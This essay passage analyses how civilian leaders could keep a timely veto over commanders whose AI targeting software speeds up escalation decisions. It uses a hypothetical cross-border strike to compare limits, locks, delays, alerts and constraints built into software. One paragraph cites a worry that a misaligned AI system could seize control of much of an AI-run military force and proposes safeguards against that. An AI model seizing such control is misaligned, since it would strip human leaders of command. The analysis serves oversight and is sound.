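These arguments are strongest against detailed rules for particular weapons. They are much weaker against requirements to keep records or report failures, which leave commanders free to act. The argument about speed is also weaker than it looks, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and Trump's memorandum calls for the Pentagon to review its directive just as often. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revised directive, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress could make a difference by putting into law the human role in decisions to use force.

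## What could keep a civilian veto effective against a faster commander?

The most dependable safeguard is an order that forbids a commander to widen a war without civilian leaders' approval, because a slow decision then delays the attack rather than letting it go ahead. Presidents have long given such orders. But troops may have to wait under fire, and no order covers every case. Leaders can also withhold certain powers, impose a delay, get information from sources other than the commander, or build their intentions into the commander's software.

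### A supply route across a border

Suppose a president authorises a theatre commander to destroy missile launch sites in country A. Two weeks later, the commander's staff discover that trucks are bringing the missiles from depots in country B, which has stayed out of the war. The commander's AI software proposes 30 targets there within ten minutes. The attack can start three hours after the commander decides on it, whereas his staff would have needed two days without the software.

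Suppose the commander's routine report reaches the White House two hours after his decision, officials deliberate for two hours, and their order takes ten minutes to reach him. These figures are invented, though Truman's officials deliberated for about that long over the Yalu bridges. A veto works only if all three steps are finished before the attack. They take four hours and ten minutes, so leaders would have had almost 44 hours to spare under the two-day plan, but they are 70 minutes late under the three-hour plan.

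| Safeguard | When leaders learn of the plan | Earliest attack | Room for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | After 2 hours | After 3 hours | Order arrives 1 hour 10 minutes late |
| Order limiting attacks to country A | When the commander asks | After leaders say yes | No deadline |
| Weapons locked against targets in B | When the commander asks | After leaders release them | No deadline |
| Six-hour delay once Washington confirms the notice | After 2 hours | After 8 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes to spare |
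| Automatic alert to Washington | After 5 minutes | After 3 hours | 45 minutes to spare |
| Firm rule in the software | When the commander asks for an exception | After leaders say yes | No deadline |

### Limits set in advance

The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper for American headquarters, describes a commander's authorities as the "left and right limits" of his freedom of action. One of its examples is President Barack Obama's decision in March 2011 not to send ground troops into Libya, which military planners then had to work within.

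In the cross-border case, a limit on area works best. If the order covers only country A, the commander has to ask before attacking B, and he cannot treat silence as consent. A limit on the type of target depends more on its wording. "Launch sites" clearly excludes depots, but "launch sites and supporting facilities" might include them. A limit on the number of strikes would not help, because a single strike on B could widen the war. That limit would be more useful against a campaign that grows by hundreds of targets a week, since leaders would have to review the campaign whenever the commander reached it.

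The drawback is that the enemy gets a sanctuary and can store missiles a mile beyond the border. The commander can still attack the trucks once they enter A, much as American bombers attacked the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges.

A commander is most likely to get around the limit by invoking self-defence. According to the Joint Staff J7, American commanders always keep the authority to defend their units. That authority would probably cover striking a launcher in B that was about to fire at American troops. The case for striking a depot is weaker, but a worried commander could argue that it was part of the same threat. The order should therefore specify how imminent an attack must be before the commander may fire across the border.

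Critics of advance limits object that nobody can foresee every case. The Joint Staff's trainers, who had seen rules of engagement fall behind events and put forces at risk, recommended that staffs predict which extra permissions they might need and request them early. Planners could have asked before the war what to do if missiles came from B, and leaders could have considered the question without a three-hour deadline. But permission granted in advance would bring back the problem of who judges whether its conditions have been met.

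### Powers withheld from the theatre

An order works only if the commander obeys it. With nuclear weapons, presidents did more than give orders. They first kept the bombs in civilian custody and later used coded locks. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests similar protection for armed forces in which AI systems have replaced many of the people. He worries that a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned system could seize much of such a force at once. He proposes authenticating orders cryptographically, limiting how much of the force any one person or system controls, and requiring more than one party to authorize its use.

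A lock that needed a second party would help with the depots. It could keep the weapons from being used against any target inside B until someone in Washington released them. Authentication would not help, because the commander's order would be genuine.

A lock creates the same sanctuary as the order, and jamming or a broken link could also keep the release from arriving. Even ordinary approval rules slow decisions. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that colonels now make targeting decisions that captains should make, and that "precious time is lost" as requests go up the chain. A lock can also fail if leaders open it early in a crisis as a precaution and then forget to close it.

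Torges expects commanders to welcome safeguards that protect their control and resist those that restrict them. A president would therefore probably accept a lock on a theatre commander but refuse one that required a second signature for his own orders. The lock he accepted would guard against another MacArthur, but not against a president who wanted to escalate the war himself.

### Compulsory delays

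In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that friction used to make officers pause and reflect, and that AI removes that friction. They propose restoring some of it with compulsory human checkpoints when an operation reaches a set level of escalation, enforced reviews, and records that investigators can audit. The first strike in a new country is an obvious place for a checkpoint.

A mandatory delay gives leaders more time before the attack, but only if it starts when Washington confirms that it has received the notice. Suppose the delay is six hours and leaders need two hours and ten minutes after the notice arrives. If the delay started with the commander's decision and his message took four hours to arrive, they would have only two hours left.

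Leaders must also decide what happens when the delay ends. If the commander may then attack unless he hears otherwise, officials who cannot agree will lose their veto. If he needs explicit approval, the delay prevents leaders from giving it too quickly, which an ordinary approval rule does not. A mandatory overnight delay might have kept Truman from halting the bridge raid and then allowing it on the same day.

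The objection that people could die during a delay is serious. If the enemy fires four missiles an hour and one in eight gets through, a six-hour wait means three more hits. Country B could also use the time to hide the missiles or attack first, particularly if it knew how long the Americans had to wait. But an attack on B might bring its whole army into the war. Delaying a strike is easier to justify when the target is a depot, which does not move, than when it is a launcher preparing to fire. Leaders could exempt urgent threats from the delay, but commanders would then have a reason to call every threat urgent.

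### Information that does not come from the commander

Leaders could instead learn of the plan sooner. If the targeting software alerted the White House whenever an officer put a target in B into a strike plan, officials would hear within minutes, and in this example their order would arrive 45 minutes before the attack. The commander would not have to wait, so an alert would hinder combat less than any of the other measures.

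The alert has to come at the right stage. If the software reported every possible target near the border, officials would soon ignore the alerts, but if it waited for the commander's final approval, they might have no time left. The 45-minute margin is also small enough that one more telephone call to an ally could use it up.

Leaders can learn from an alert what the commander intends to do, but not whether he is right about the enemy. The alert would repeat any mistake in his software, so an intelligence agency outside his command should check where the missiles come from and whether country B's government knows about them. If smugglers are sending them, a call to B's president might stop the trucks carrying them faster than bombing would.

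### Mission command

Officers may see most of these measures as an attack on mission command, the doctrine that leaders should say what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. The Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019) bases the doctrine on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. It also limits what subordinates may do on their own initiative.

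Under Army doctrine, subordinates as far as possible report what they intend to do and then do it "unless their commander specifically denies them permission", so a veto has to reach them before they act. If they are unsure whether to ask first or seize a fleeting opportunity, the Department of the Army tells them to act, provided they stay within their commander's intent. A commander told to stop the missile attacks could sincerely believe that the president wanted the depots bombed.

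But the same manual says that commanders should identify the decisions they cannot delegate. It lists risk, rules of engagement, and legal and ethical ambiguity among the reasons to adjust their control. A president can therefore reserve the decision about which countries to fight in and let the commander decide how to fight there, without abandoning mission command. The manual governs the Army, not the President, but the generals who run theatres have spent their careers under doctrine like it.

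Experts disagree about whether AI strengthens mission command, which goes back to 19th-century Prussia. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes mission command mainly to that century's technology, which let armies move so fast and over such distances that no general could direct a whole battle himself. Modern networks weaken that reason for delegating because they let a distant headquarters watch a battle live.

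Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that AI can strengthen mission command. Software would condense data from the field and send each unit only what it needs, so junior officers could make more decisions themselves. They cite reports that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. But they warn that the same data could tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They support their argument mostly with descriptions of systems, so it remains unclear how officers would behave.

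Earlier technology had mixed effects on mission command. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, studied American forces from 1989 to 1993, as they adopted satellite navigation, better radios, night vision and airborne radar. They scored doctrines, technologies and operations −1, 0 or +1 for their effect on mission command. Equipment that soldiers used themselves mostly helped, while systems that linked the levels of command tended to reduce trust between those levels. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and the study concentrates on battalions and smaller units, so it provides little evidence about presidents.

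Speed also gives armed forces a reason to delegate more. The former US Joint Forces Command urged commanders to become "uncomfortably decentralized" to decide faster than the enemy, according to Inside Defense. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects commander's intent to become decisive once AI makes war too fast for human thought. But delegation requires officers with good judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers lose that judgement if machines do the work that would have developed it.

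AI will probably make delegation more useful for units hunting launchers and less necessary for high-level decisions. The unit has minutes to act, and software can give it a better picture of what is nearby. The decision to attack B depends on alliances and B's likely reaction, which the president's advisers should understand better than the unit.

### Watching without meddling

Leaders who receive live information may start choosing targets themselves. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, thinks people exaggerate this danger. He reviewed civilian oversight of American operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little oversight had done far more harm than too much. His conclusion depends partly on how he classifies disputed cases such as the intervention in Somalia, which he counts as too little oversight but others have used as a warning against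 meddling.

Lamb suggests a useful test: leaders should overrule a subordinate only when their wider view shows them a danger to the whole enterprise that he cannot see, and not because they remember doing his job differently. A president would have good reason to stop the attack if he knew that B was about to close the supply route, but not if he had watched an hour of drone video and preferred a different launcher.

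The political scientist Saideman (2017) distinguishes how closely leaders watch commanders from how much freedom they allow, and he tends to prefer close watching with a lot of freedom. Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the invasion of Grenada in 1983, seems to have found that the two go together. According to Lamb's full study, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, Metcalf deliberately sent Washington a steady flow of information so that he could keep making his own decisions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs later said that neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense had interfered. An automatic alert might also keep Washington informed while leaving the commander free to act, if leaders intervened only in the few decisions they had reserved.

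### Political intent built into software

Annett and Giordano, both of the National Defense University, also want to build a commander's intent and political limits into the software before an operation starts, as constraints and weightings that guide it throughout. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that asking a person to approve the final strike comes "far too late", because by then algorithms have positioned forces and ranked the targets.

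Their model treats the software's behaviour as a spectrum. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the war, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting W(f) strengthens or weakens the software's own tendencies A(f) at each frequency f. They do not spell out the formula in words, but it is presumably

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

where S(f) is what the system actually does. The weighting would preserve the aim of keeping the war inside country A and dampen a sudden impulse to attack B. But Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision to bomb a depot. They also use S(f) for the system's behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in a caption, so the model is better read as an analogy than as a design.

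Civilian leaders can restrict targeting software with a weighting or a firm rule. Suppose the software scores targets by military value and multiplies the score of anything in country B, which is outside the war, by 0.1. A depot worth 100 points drops to 10, but it still ranks above a launch site worth 8. The weighting makes a wider war less likely without ruling it out, since a valuable enough target can outweigh it. A firm rule against attacking B would exclude the depot whatever its score. MacArthur's orders in 1950 contained both a firm rule and a weaker limit, and he set aside the weaker one.

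Like an order limiting the area, a firm rule changes the timing because the commander has to ask for an exception before attacking. It doesn't slow him much while he is attacking permitted targets. But the software should block only the attack and keep showing the depots, or the commander and Washington might not find out where the missiles come from. The rule could also become outdated. If B's government asked the United States to destroy the smugglers' depots, the software would still block the attack until someone changed the setting.

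Civilian control depends heavily on whose intent goes into the software. If officers had programmed it with MacArthur's intent in October 1950, it would have searched for the fastest way to the Yalu. The President's limits would have to override the commander's aims, and the commander must not be able to change those limits. Annett and Giordano accept that authority would shift to the people who design and adjust such systems, so civilian leaders would need to know who those people were and what they had changed.

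Software also can't apply a condition more accurately than its data allow. A rule to halt the advance if large Chinese forces entered Korea would have relied on the same low estimates that misled MacArthur. Air University's *Mission Command* describes a partial remedy in which officers can ask the software why it reached a conclusion. They can then compare its reasons with what they know and with their senior commander's intent.

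Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that legal and political limits work better when built into the software than when applied through occasional outside reviews. She would keep a person in direct control of decisions that commit a country to further action. She writes that decision-based AI can "compress opportunities for political intervention", which is a good reason to keep some outside review too.

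### What armed forces have tried

Limits on where commanders may fight and what they may attack have the longest record, and governments have used them with every kind of weapon. Governments have hardly tried the newer ideas.

| Safeguard | Tried in practice | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | Limits on area, targets and types of force, as in Korea and Libya | Binding international limits on the number and duration of autonomous attacks |
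| Withheld powers | Nuclear custody and coded locks; approval of some strikes at higher headquarters | A second key for conventional forces run by AI |
| Compulsory delays | Approval rules that take time as a side effect | A fixed wait before steps that widen a war |
| Independent information | Separate intelligence agencies; displays that several headquarters share | An automatic alert to the White House when a plan crosses a border |
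| Intent in software | Some preset actions at one American headquarters | A system that carries a president's political limits throughout a campaign |

US European Command, the headquarters in the last row, has built AI into its decision-making, including "predetermined actions through autonomous agents", according to War on the Rocks. That phrase could cover anything from sending a routine message to moving forces, and it does not show that the software contains political limits. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes existing warning systems that can pause or stop an attack after detecting a risk, such as civilians nearby, but gives no figures on how well they work. Recognising a civilian is also a different problem from recognising a step that could start another war.

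The most detailed international text is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts. It says that states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that an autonomous weapon can carry out on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be able to switch it off in time. The draft would also ban using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Commenting on a July 2026 version, the ICRC (2026) wrote that this ban reflects the existing law against indiscriminate attacks.

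Governments have not agreed to make any of this binding. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the final agreement. The campaign group WILPF says the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" at an earlier session. Even a binding version of the draft would probably not apply to the depots in country B, because it covers weapons that select their own targets, and the commander in that case chooses the targets from a list.
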